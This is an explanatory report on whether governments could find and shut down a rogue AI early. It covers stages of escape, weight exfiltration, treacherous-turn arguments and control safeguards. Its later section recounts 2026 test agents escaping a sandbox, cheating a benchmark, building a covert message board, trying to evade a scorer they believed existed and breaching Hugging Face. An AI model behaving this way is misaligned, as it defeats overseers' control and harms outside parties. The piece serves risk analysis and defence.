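# Can State Security Institutions Contain a Rogue AI at an Early Stage?

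## What is a rogue AI, and what would it mean to contain one early?

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and operators did not authorise and acts outside their control. The term covers small cases, such as a program that breaks into another computer to cheat on a test, and very large ones, such as a system that copies itself onto machines around the world and survives every attempt to remove it. Small cases have happened, but the large ones exist only in scenarios so far.

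Most research on rogue AI is about how to prevent AI systems from going rogue. Research on how to respond once one has is newer. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) dates the most directly relevant work to 2025. Part of this subject is whether state security institutions, with advanced AI of their own, could find and remove a rogue AI before it grew too strong or spread too widely. These institutions are intelligence agencies, military and cyber commands, police, homeland security bodies and the leaders who direct them.

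### Weights, chips and agents

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model gives useful output. A large model has billions or trillions of weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable chips can run the model. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Deleting one copy of the file leaves any other copies intact. But the model can't run without chips and electricity, and the chips are expensive, use a lot of power and are mostly in commercial data centres.

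Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone with the hardware can then run these open-weight models without the developer's help or knowledge.

An agent is a model that takes many actions to complete a task with little human direction. Software around the model carries out each instruction it produces, such as opening a page or running a program, and returns the result so that the model can produce the next one. This lets an agent log in to accounts, install programs and spend money, whereas a chatbot without such software can do harm only through the answers it gives its user.

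### Rogue AI and loss of control

Loss of control is a narrower and graver idea. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to guide, reserves the term for scenarios in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left unclear whether the term covered cases where recovery was possible but ruinously expensive. The newer wording includes them. The older phrase is still used elsewhere, including in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which also counts cases where people passively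 cede control to machines. Security institutions have little to do with those cases and are concerned with systems that actively work against the people trying to stop them.

By this definition, if an AI escapes on Monday and its developer switches it off on Tuesday, it has gone rogue but has not caused a loss of control. Containing a rogue AI early means keeping it from causing a loss of control.

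According to Bengio and colleagues, people would lose control of AI systems only if the systems were able to undermine that control, tended to use this ability, and were in a setting that gave them the opportunity. A security service can do little about a model's abilities or tendencies once the model exists, but it can limit the opportunity by taking away network access, computing power or money.

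Experts disagree widely on how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others expect either that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" and considers that enough reason to keep watching for the component abilities. Those who count on monitoring are in effect predicting that early containment will work, which is itself disputed.

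### The stages of an escape

An escape could pass through five stages, and switching the system off takes different work at each.

A rogue AI would probably begin inside the developer's systems, where AI companies run agents on their own research and code. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covered the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents plausibly had the means and a motive to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents works on its own without anyone knowing. If the developer's engineers know about a rogue deployment, they should be able to end it with a few commands, because they control the machines and can stop any program on them.

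An agent might next act on the open internet while its model still runs on the developer's machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model behind such an agent chooses each new action in the developer's data centre, so shutting it down there ends the agent's activity everywhere. Stolen passwords and stray programs may remain on other people's computers, but clearing those up is ordinary security work, with no intelligent opponent left to undo it.

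The AI's weights might then be copied to a machine outside the company. Once that copy is running, the developer can no longer send it commands. Someone has to find the machine and persuade or compel whoever controls it to turn it off. That could mean calling a cloud company, getting a search warrant, or asking a foreign government that may not want to help.

One outside copy could make many more and earn money to run them. METR (2024) uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities this would need: getting and managing resources, evading shutdown and coping with new obstacles. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the identity checks that cloud companies run before renting out computers. A system that could get past such obstacles and pay its bills could replace the copies it lost. To switch it off, authorities would then have to remove copies in many places at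 once, faster than new ones appeared, and cut off the money.

The last stage is a foothold in physical systems. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. People currently run all of these and can withhold them from an AI. If a rogue AI controlled enough of them, directly or through human allies, turning it off could mean shutting down power and industry that people also depend on, or taking sites by force.

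For containment, the early stage is the period before a rogue AI has enough copies, money, allies or physical means to survive a determined attempt to remove it. It includes everything up to the first few outside copies and perhaps somewhat beyond. No one can say exactly where it ends, and that depends as much on the pursuers as on the AI. A handful of copies in countries that refuse to cooperate may be harder to remove than hundreds hosted by one cooperative cloud company. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

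### Why the weights matter most

Copying the weights to an outside machine changes the problem more than any of the other steps. Until then, one company can shut the system down and has the records of what the agent did and a list of the machines involved, so a government that wants the system stopped only has to contact that company. Afterwards, the number of copies is unknown, and stopping every known copy does not show that no others are running.

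That is why it is hard to close a case even when the weights probably never moved. *…but have the weights left the server?*, a commentary on the July incident, called on OpenAI to show that no copy of the model was running on someone else's computer, though it conceded that such a copy did not seem very likely. OpenAI can search its own logs for a large outgoing transfer, but an outside official has to take the company's word or get access to the same logs.

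A single stolen copy could still be contained. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, which makes them harder to transfer quickly and unnoticed, and running a copy requires a powerful set of chips. Far fewer places could run such a model than could hide the file. But an idle file does no harm and attracts no attention until a person or program starts the model again.

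An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need to escape its developer's control, because the model's weights already sit on many machines that the developer can't shut down. The agent may be less capable than the best secret models, but the authorities would have to start their search after the weights had spread, which is the situation they most want to avoid.

### Degrees of loss of control

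How far a rogue AI has spread is a separate question from how much damage it does. Stix and colleagues sort outcomes by damage, on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI from doing more and halting the process it has already set going. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain.
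- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The purpose is partly to prevent false alarms. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, for instance, refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues observe that this could cover a coding agent that wiped a company's database against instructions, which would be expensive but wouldn't require a military response.

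To draw the boundaries they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include pandemics, a war and disruption of critical infrastructure. For the upper limit of Deviation they took $1.4 billion, which is the $1 billion at which a US government risk assessment of 2011 counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. They then placed each scenario on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

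score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The $1.4 billion line corresponds to a score of 62. Even the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71, so all 12 are beyond Deviation.

For early containment the method has a serious weakness. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes, on the reasoning that harm which lasts longer costs more. They call the two roughly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted and invite others to find a better proxy. But a rogue AI that had quietly copied itself to outside servers and harmed nobody would score close to zero on both, even though it might already be very hard to stop. Money lost is a poor alarm for this kind of threat. A government that waited for $1.4 billion in damage could miss the whole period in which removal was cheap. (Stix and colleagues offer the figure as context for classifying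 outcomes and do not propose it as a trigger for action.)

### Containing, neutralising, recovering

Containment is stopping a rogue AI from spreading or doing further harm, even if copies of it survive, for example by cutting off a data centre's network connection. Neutralisation, which people often call containment, is removing or disabling every working copy, so that the authorities can safely reconnect the data centre. Recovery is repairing the damage, including any caused by the containment measures.

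Gruetzemacher argues that the order is strict because lifting containment before neutralisation lets the system spread again. Suppose a system has 1,000 copies and the authorities shut down 99 per cent of them, leaving ten. If those ten can double their number freely once the restrictions end, they pass 1,000 again after seven doublings. Even one copy that lies dormant during the search is enough to restart this growth, and Gruetzemacher counts dormant copies among the main difficulties with a system that actively resists removal.

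Meanwhile, containment becomes more disruptive each day that businesses and hospitals go without their networks. A government that can contain a rogue AI but cannot neutralise it has therefore only gained time, and must decide how long to continue the disruption without knowing whether any copies remain.

### Whose job, and whose machines

No country has a single force for containing a rogue AI. In the United States, the FBI investigates computer crime, the National Security Agency gathers intelligence from foreign communications, Cyber Command runs military operations in computer networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps defend civilian systems. Many other countries divide the work similarly. There are also newer bodies that specialise in AI, and their remits vary. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes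 that the mandate of South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

State security institutions own little of what they would need to contain a rogue AI. Private companies own most of the leading models, the logs of what agents did and the data centres where they run. Bengio and colleagues write that developers hold critical information about their systems that outsiders lack, and that the leading companies use more capable models internally than any available to the public. Somani and colleagues found that detection depends on tests and monitoring by the developers themselves, with limited checking by independent evaluators. In July, Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion into its own systems and then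 reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### The steps of a response

A state that wanted to remove a rogue AI early would have to complete five steps: notice, identify, decide, act and verify. Security teams already use roughly this procedure for computer intrusions, and a failure at any step can make the whole effort fail. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, all five would succeed about one time in three. The real odds could be better, because a government may get a second try while the system is still weak, or worse, because a failed first attempt may teach the system what to avoid.

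Noticing means detecting signs that something is wrong. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses the intelligence services' term for this, "indications and warning". Identifying means working out that the cause is an AI acting on its own, rather than a criminal gang or foreign state using one, and learning which model it is and where it is running. Somebody must then decide to intervene, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Acting means having both the legal power and the technical means to shut down the right machines. Verifying means confirming that no working copy remains, including on machines that nobody has thought to search.

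## Why do some expect states to win an early contest, and others expect them to lose?

No government has yet had to remove an AI that was fighting back, so no one knows from experience whether a state would complete all five steps in time. People who expect states to win usually point to how little an escaped AI would have at first, while those who expect them to lose usually doubt that the contest would begin while the AI was still weak.

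### What an escaped AI would lack

Governments have armies, police, courts and large budgets, and they can order a company to unplug a machine. An AI that has just copied itself to a rented server has none of this. It needs a cloud company to keep the server running, a payment service to move its money, and probably people to do things it can't do itself. Any of them could cut it off. The AI may be cleverer than its pursuers, but it still needs time to acquire money, chips and allies, so a state that started early enough could make several mistakes and still win.

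The concentration of AI hardware also favours the state. Even Barnett (2026), a pessimist, reports in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and that a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI.

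A state's resources could make up for an AI's greater skill, as extra pieces can in chess. Azulay, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, says he could beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, if it started without its queen. He was comparing the extra pieces to safeguards inside AI companies. Unlike a chess program, though, a rogue AI could hide, and it could hire or deceive people the state was relying on.

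A state's advantage in total resources also matters less if its main problem is finding the AI. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, while a few can run the finished model. A government could therefore control nearly all the chips in its territory and still miss the few running the AI.

### Defences built in advance

The balance of resources would change as AI improved, and defenders would gain from the improvement too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, a superhuman AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objected that the leading AI in this story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same.

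Buterin worked through the example of disease. Better indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne virus fourfold, tests that detect infection immediately might cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences might cut it 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut the spread 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so after an 18-fold cut each case would cause about one new case at most, and the outbreak would stall. Buterin also expects software to become safer, because developers with good bug-finding AI could fix a program before releasing it.

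These defences wouldn't have to be perfect. Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. Gruetzemacher expects a similar effect from sturdier infrastructure and food supplies, which would also make leaders more willing to order a drastic shutdown. Both assume the AI weighs its chances sensibly and has something to lose. A newly escaped system may have very little to lose if it expects its developer to delete it.

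Buterin calls his argument speculative, and it only partly supports the idea of security services hunting rogue AIs. He fears that a powerful AI could take over any central defence system, so he prefers local authorities, widely shared technology and a world with fewer weak points. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that this is preferable where possible but doubts that it is always possible. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour.

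Kokotajlo's main objection was that people would ask the hostile AI itself to design the defences. In his scenario, it is the strongest AI and already has the trust of its developer and the US government. It could do good work on every project except the ones that would stop it. Kokotajlo also feared that a friendly AI six months behind the hostile one would lose. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought six months mattered less because both a takeover and the defences against it would need years of physical construction. To check for sabotage, he suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, asking human experts for their own 50, and looking for good ideas that the AI had left out. Kokotajlo replied that some people would become suspicious but would struggle to persuade enough others.

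The two men were partly describing different contests. An AI on a rented server lacks the state's resources, whereas an AI that officials already trust and use can draw on many of them. Kokotajlo wrote that in the second case the AI is the superior player and also holds "the better hand of cards". The resource argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that has escaped than for one that officials already rely on.

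Researchers at RAND have looked for protection that wouldn't depend on having the better AI. According to Gruetzemacher, Geist and Moon (2025) tried to identify fundamental limits on what a very advanced AI could do. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) propose building defences on such limits. These limits concern how much computation a problem requires, what information theory allows, and how hard it is to manipulate physical objects.

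They illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan becomes more capable, the pair move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad. The sender combines every bit of the message with one bit of a random key that is as long as the message, and uses the key only once. For every possible message of that length, exactly one key would have produced the text that AIvan intercepts, and all keys are equally likely. So the intercepted text tells AIvan nothing about which message it was:

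P(message | intercepted text) = P(message)

No amount of intelligence changes this. Ordinary encryption is less secure because it relies on mathematical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve quickly.

AIvan could still try to talk Alice into handing over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that a system can require several people to approve a sensitive action. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of persuading any one guard. If four guards must all agree and each decides independently, its chance is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of cases, at least one guard has refused and can raise the alarm. The AI's chance could be much higher if the guards' decisions are not independent, since one forged order from a shared superior might fool all four.

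Critics of this approach think it relies on measures that human attackers have already beaten. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges that had no internet connection. A shielded room also fails if someone carries a device out of it. In informal role-plays in the 2000s, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded some volunteers to let him out. The critics also doubt that governments could put such safeguards around every weapon, water supply and power plant before they were needed.

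Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that layers of defence, though imperfect, could slow a superintelligent attacker, force it to use more resources and give people time to notice it. If this worked, it would help against any hostile AI, including one built on an open-weight model or directed by a criminal. It would help early containment mainly by lengthening the early stage, because a rogue AI would need more time to seize anything important, but someone would still have to find the AI and turn it off.

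### Acting too soon, or lying in wait

Time helps a state only if it knows it is in a contest. One reason for optimism is that some rogue AIs would probably reveal themselves too early. An AI that plans to break free has to judge when it is strong enough, which means predicting how engineers, companies and governments would respond. It can't test those predictions without risking exposure, and it can't wait indefinitely, because its developer may replace it with a newer model or a rival AI may act first. Among many such AIs, the first to act would tend to be the one that most overestimated its chances.

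A toy calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 AIs are secretly planning attacks and that each really needs ten years to prepare. Their own estimates of the time they need form a bell curve around ten years, with a standard deviation of two years. The average AI judges correctly. But the first attack comes from the AI with the lowest of the 1,000 estimates, which on average lies 3.24 standard deviations below the middle:

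expected time of first attack = 10 − (3.24 × 2) ≈ 3.5 years

With ten AIs the answer is 6.9 years, and with three it is 8.3. Even a few plotters would on average produce an attack well before it was ready. If the authorities defeated it, they would know to look for others.

The calculation assumes that the AIs' errors are independent. Abram Demski, replying to Kokotajlo's post, observed that even thousands of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. These systems might well misjudge the world in similar ways, leaving fewer reckless outliers. If the correlation between any two estimates were 0.9, the first of 1,000 AIs to attack would do so after about eight years, roughly the same as with four independent AIs. Copies of a single model might be even more alike.

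A second assumption is that the AI's first move would be an open attack. An overconfident AI that tried to seize a power grid would attract attention, but one that copied itself to a rented server six years too early might go unnoticed, and the mistake could even help it. The agents that got out in 2026 support the idea that flawed systems act clumsily, but they provide little evidence about systems that would choose to wait.

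The opposing argument starts from the fact that almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody switches you off. A capable AI with aims its developers would reject could work out that revealing those aims would get it retrained or deleted. It would therefore behave well while weak and act on those aims only once resistance was futile. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this change a treacherous turn.

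If that is right, good behaviour is poor evidence of safety. Suppose a harmless model and a model that is hiding harmful aims each pass 99 per cent of their safety tests. A pass then doesn't change the odds that a model is harmless. Tests help only if the deceptive model sometimes fails where the harmless one passes, for instance because it can't always hide its aims.

The two arguments lead to different predictions about the order of events. If abilities grow gradually, there should be a period when some AIs want to escape but are bad at hiding it, and states would meet those AIs first. If abilities jump, the first AI that wants to escape might already be good at hiding it. No serious rogue AI has appeared so far, which is consistent with both arguments.

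### Would a warning change anything?

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a failed attack by a clumsy AI might not help much. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a rogue superintelligence would give no warning and that humanity would have essentially lost once one existed. Any warning would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might say that the world needed better AI to fight pandemics.

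Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to bad news. An escape attempt only slightly more competent than the last would get little attention, and an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't do a tenth of the damage a superintelligence could. And developers might not know what to fix. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes and rebuilt the spacecraft. But when a model misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares write, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

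History has examples on both sides. The Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and scientists still dispute whether it came from a laboratory, but governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Cyberattacks show that the reaction depends on whom an event inconveniences. In 2015 hackers cut the electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for several hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol and the White House stepped in. An AI that quietly copied itself would be more like the Ukrainian case, or even less visible.

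The response to the hacking incidents of 2026 was mixed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed. Yudkowsky and Soares say people met earlier signs with a "collective shrug". The response in 2026 was stronger than that, but well short of the halt they want.

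Much of this debate concerns whether a warning would lead governments to stop AI development. Early containment requires less of them, because an intelligence agency can start looking for stray copies, and a government can rehearse a shutdown, without a treaty or an angry public. A warning that fails to change AI policy could therefore still improve the odds of catching the next rogue system. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a minor disaster could set off a drastic response if officials already had one in mind. They cite the American invasion of Iraq, which some officials had wanted before the September 11 attacks and which followed them even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks.

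### Copies that nobody can prove gone

Even a state that received a clear warning might be too late to remove every copy. Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse, and five as almost impossible to reverse. The last group includes the release of models that can replicate and adapt autonomously. These ratings are his judgement, and he gives no probabilities for them. He also notes that some self-copying systems might spread widely without being able to do great harm.

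Barnett calls the verified deletion of a model an unsolved problem, partly because of how companies make models. Developers run many instances of the weights on different chips during training and save numerous intermediate versions, so many copies exist before anyone uses the model. A portable drive can hold the weights of even the largest open-weight models, and somebody might have taken a copy before a government began watching the developer. Even tamper-proof logs wouldn't rule out a hidden copy, because an attacker could in principle reconstruct the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider.

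Part of this difficulty arises because Barnett asks whether rival states could prove to one another that a forbidden model no longer existed. Police pursuing a rogue AI only need to stop it running. They could leave an idle copy alone for years if the authorities controlled enough of the hardware that could run it. Barnett doubts the authorities would control enough, since he thinks a dangerous model could very likely run on a small cluster that nobody monitors.

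Better training methods make containment harder over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, a model that took 100,000 GPUs to train would take about 1,200 four years later, in a run of the same length. A state that had removed one rogue AI might face another, built without a large data centre. Nobody knows at what point this would become unmanageable. Barnett expects governments to recognise such thresholds only after passing them, so he wants governments to track chips and monitor developers now.

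### How long will rogue AIs stay weak?

At present the main protection seems to be that AI systems aren't capable enough. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

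This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. They became less comfortable about one safeguard after reading examples missing from the public text, which suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

METR similarly concluded that the agents inside four AI companies in February and March couldn't have made a rogue deployment highly robust. Both findings support the optimists for now, since a determined effort to remove a rogue AI of that kind would probably succeed.

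But this kind of protection disappears as models improve, unless safeguards or alignment improve enough to replace it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after tests in which models misled their evaluators and, in one experiment, shut down a competing agent.

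Capabilities are also rising faster than before. METR estimated in November that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express summarised this as about two years of earlier progress in one, with AI assistance accounting for most of the acceleration. By October the company had finished training two further models that the July verdict didn't cover. METR discloses an unusual limitation of these figures in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026): Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

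A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered the danger that AI would speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to manage it. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A government that plans to prepare once the danger is obvious may have less time than the low risk suggests.

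### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement depends on questions of fact, some of which further testing and monitoring could help to answer:

- How much more capable is each new model than the last? Small steps would give states weak rogue AIs to learn from, while one large step could make their first serious opponent too strong for them.
- Can a model conceal its aims and abilities from the people who test it, and can it do so before it is able to survive outside?
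- Do models from different companies make the same mistakes? The more alike they are, the less likely it is that a reckless one will give the others away.
- How few chips can run a dangerous model, and how many clusters of that size does no government know about?
- Would a rogue AI be a fugitive on rented machines, or would it already be running inside companies and ministries that trusted it?
- How much harm would officials need to see before they acted against an AI that had so far done very little?

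## What happened when AI agents escaped their developers in 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorised attack. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside review of what the agents did and why. They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research.

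The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. To measure the models at full strength, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to public products. It had placed each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent off the internet. The test includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, many of which are probably impossible. Agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat, often together. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

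OpenAI says the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to find solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI would score them. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify cheats, so they looked for a way round it. OpenAI did not actually use such a scorer.

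### Two months of missed signals

On 8 May, during training, an agent tried to get around its internet block because its task depended on files it couldn't reach. On 12 May, another agent left a note on one of OpenAI's internal services, asking for a file. Other agents found the note the next day and added their own, turning the service into a message board that OpenAI hadn't planned.

Also on 13 May, agents began probing Hugging Face. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found the traces only in September. He told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two users' accounts and used them to send the site unusual files (*OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, Reuters report in The Straits Times). Two outside experts agreed that this matched the agents' known behaviour, though there was no evidence that the probing had led to a breach. OpenAI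 replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May. Its August report does mention an agent using a Hugging Face user's credential that day, but the researchers thought the probing went further. If they are right, part of the probing went unrecognised for about four months.

OpenAI staff saw some of the agents' misbehaviour as it happened. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it failed. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the flaw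 and replaced the service with a clean version. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board.

OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and people investigated both. They dealt with a compromised piece of software and let the agents continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. The clean-up deleted the old messages, but the agents kept the habit of communicating this way because the research model behind most of them had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

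Four people familiar with the company's methods told Reuters that it often runs several tests at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. An outside security service would have had the same problem, with less access to the data.

### The break-in, and what stopped it

From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the new board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

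Some people hope that reckless AIs will give the cautious ones away, which depends on different AIs making different choices. In this case, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, mostly soon after they found it. One agent's discovery could draw in hundreds of others within hours. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they took part because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

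The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines on Saturday 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several groups of machines. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Bloomberg's sources, who thought a human hacker would have needed weeks.

The damage was small by comparison. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and took passwords and some internal data, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' about 17,600 actions failed. A Hugging Face employee also noticed that the agents had run every destructive cloud command only as a simulation.

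Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company caught the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses AI to separate real threats from routine alerts. Its staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, after the commercial models they first tried refused to help. The dwell time, which is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, was about two days at most. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend may have slowed its response.

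It is less clear how much Hugging Face's defences decided the outcome. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because so many stopped together and the agents hadn't discussed running out of budget. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so this was probably luck. By the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, their activity had already fallen sharply.

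Those agents put up little resistance. Some noticed that their stolen passwords had stopped working and decided to wait, and one posted a message telling the others that this route no longer worked. Hugging Face showed that a well-prepared company could catch such an attack, but it never had to fight the full group.

### From disclosure to shutdown

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that it didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI took another four days to recognise its own agents, and nine more to shut down the last version of the research model:

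- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Nothing yet linked this to Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI began cutting off the agents' access.
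- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly disclosed that its models were responsible.
- **23 July:** By this date, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model and its close relatives.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it.
- **29 July:** OpenAI shut down one more version, which it had identified after the main shutdown.

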